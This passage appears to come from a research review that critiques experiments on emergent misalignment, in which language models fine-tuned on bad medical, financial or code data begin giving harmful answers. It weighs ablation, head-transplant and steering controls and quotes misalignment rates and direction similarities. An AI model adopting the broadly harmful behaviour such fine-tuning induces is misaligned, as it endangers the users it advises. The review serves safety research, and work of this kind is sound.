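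The benign variant could have helped identify those changes, but the test was too limited. Replacing the heads chosen for the medical variant hardly changed the benign variant's relative preference for harmful answers, which went from −0.151 to −0.147. This is unsurprising, since the benign variant had no emergent misalignment to remove. A more informative test would have checked whether it still gave the medical answers it had learned. Haseeb and Tahir acknowledge that this control doesn't establish that the heads are specific to misalignment.

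They also transplanted the outputs of three heads from one misaligned variant to another. These heads ranked in the top five for every misaligned variant. On average, the transplanted outputs restored between 59% and 119% of the effect that the recipient's own heads had on its preference for harmful answers. All the donors were misaligned. If a benign donor had restored as much, the effect would probably have come from the fine-tuning recipe that donor and recipient shared.

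Nadaf measured how similar the activation shifts of the three misaligned 14-billion-parameter variants were. After removing a component common to all of them, the similarity score was 0.90, compared with 0.11 for adapters with random weights. But random adapters have never been trained, so they don't show how much of the similarity ordinary training would produce. Adapters trained on benign data would be a better comparison.

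Another of Nadaf's experiments shows how easily a measurement can pick up the general effects of fine-tuning. Training on benign examples from four subjects raised the log-probability of a set of misaligned answers by 115.2 nats, almost as much as the 128.2 nats from training on bad examples. (An increase of one nat multiplies a probability by about 2.7.) Yet when the models wrote their own answers, 1.0% were misaligned after benign training and 26.9% after bad training. A causal test that uses only log-probabilities could therefore mistake an ordinary effect of fine-tuning for misalignment. Comparing harmful answers with harmless ones, as Haseeb and Tahir did, reduces this problem, but judging generated text is safer.

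The most direct test of the shared shift is to remove a benign variant's average shift from the misaligned variant. None of these studies appears to report this test. If it lowered the misalignment rate from 20% to 5%, ablating the misaligned variant's own shift would have to lower the rate well below 5% before a researcher could call that shift specific to misalignment. If the rate stayed near 20%, the part of the shift shared with benign training would be an unlikely explanation.

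### Random directions and damage to other abilities

Nadaf looked for directions related to misalignment in Qwen2.5-14B-Instruct before any harmful fine-tuning. Nadaf ran the model on the same answers twice, once after a prompt that described the speaker as dangerously reckless and once after one that described the speaker as careful, and kept the main directions in which the activations differed. These directions can't contain a shift from the harmful fine-tuning, because that fine-tuning hadn't happened yet.

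Removing the directions from an already misaligned variant reduced misalignment by 36% (95% confidence interval 17% to 52%), while removing the same number of random directions increased it by 1.6%. Adding the original directions to the untouched chat model made up to 45.4% of its answers misaligned, while at least 98% remained coherent. A random vector of the same length had no such effect. These results support the idea that the chat model already had a representation related to misalignment, but suggest that removing it stops only part of the trained behaviour.

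For steering, the random control vector should be as long as the real one. For ablation, the control should remove a similar share of the activation, which Nakamura's random directions probably did not do. Nadaf acknowledges not running a control matched this way. Soligo and colleagues mention a random baseline for their ablations, but they give no figure for it in their post.

Removing Nadaf's directions throughout training had a much larger effect, reducing misalignment from 27.7% to zero, while removing random directions left it at 27.5%. But the model also stopped giving the bad advice it was being trained to give, so Nadaf can't tell whether the intervention removed misalignment or the ability to portray any bad character. A benign variant kept its trained behaviour under the same intervention, but Nadaf scored that behaviour with the same alignment judge, so a general push towards good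 answers would have produced the same result.

Few experiments test unrelated skills. Haseeb and Tahir asked 30 multiple-choice mathematics questions, and replacing the heads changed each variant's score by at most one question. Nadaf found that coherence rose from 85.9 to 96.3 out of 100 when the directions were removed during training, but did not test that model's general ability. A model that writes fluent text probably has not broken down completely, but it may still have lost some ability.

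### Other data and training methods

Soligo and colleagues tested transfer only between datasets of bad advice. Li, Dai and colleagues (2026), in *Emergent Misalignment Is Not Magical*, included other formats and found much less agreement between directions. The table gives the cosine similarity between the misalignment directions of two variants of the same base model, averaged over layers.

| Base model | Training data of the two variants | Cosine |
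|---|---|---|
| Olmo-3.1-32B | medical advice and financial advice | 0.77 |
| Olmo-3.1-32B | medical advice and insecure code | −0.04 |
| Qwen2.5-32B | medical advice and unpopular aesthetic preferences | 0.80 |
| Qwen2.5-32B | medical advice and the same advice written as code | 0.46 |
| Qwen2.5-32B | medical advice and the aesthetic preferences written as code | −0.12 |

Li and colleagues also tried to transfer an ablation between formats. Removing the medical Olmo variant's own direction lowered its misalignment rate from 4.48% to 1.30%. Removing the insecure-code variant's direction from the same medical model raised the rate to 15.28%. They don't report a random-direction control for these results, so it is unclear how unusual the increase was.

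These findings count against both simple explanations. If every misaligned variant used one common representation, the insecure-code direction should have helped. The code variants should have had the common direction too if the training procedure alone created it, assuming that Li and colleagues trained them in the same way. The format of the data seems to explain part of the agreement among advice-trained models, which would make that part a data shift. *Aligned Data Can Induce Misalignment via Context Confusion* (2026) also reports low cosine similarities between misalignment directions from different subject areas.

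Different directions can influence the same behaviour, as B and the misalignment direction did, so a vector can correct misbehaviour without being what caused it. *Activation Steering for Aligned Open-ended Generation without Sacrificing Coherence* (2026) extracted an honesty vector from the original Llama-3.3-70B and used it to steer a variant trained on risky financial advice. Steering lowered the variant's misalignment rate, which training had raised from zero to 40.7%. The vector came from a model without the harmful training, so it can't have contained that training's shared shift. But it raised the variant's honesty score above the original model's, so it did more than reverse the training.

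Changing the training method would be a harder test of the recipe explanation. Soligo and colleagues varied the size and number of LoRA adapters, and Li and colleagues used only supervised fine-tuning. Nadaf describes experiments in which Lyndon Drake and Zandi Eberstadt used a different fine-tuning method and removed a persona direction during training at two other model sizes. Misalignment fell at both sizes. But when they steered a seven-billion-parameter model away from the direction during full fine-tuning, misalignment rose from 24% to 51%, while steering with a random vector of the same length lowered it. Nadaf says they attribute the rise to the optimiser compensating for the steering.

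Those experiments show that one intervention can work under another training method, and that a similar one can backfire. They don't show whether a direction found in one variant transfers to a variant trained differently. A researcher could test this by ablating the direction from a LoRA variant trained on bad advice in a model that became misaligned through reinforcement learning, which trains on rewards instead of example answers. If this reduced misalignment without harming unrelated skills, the shared LoRA recipe couldn't explain the transfer.
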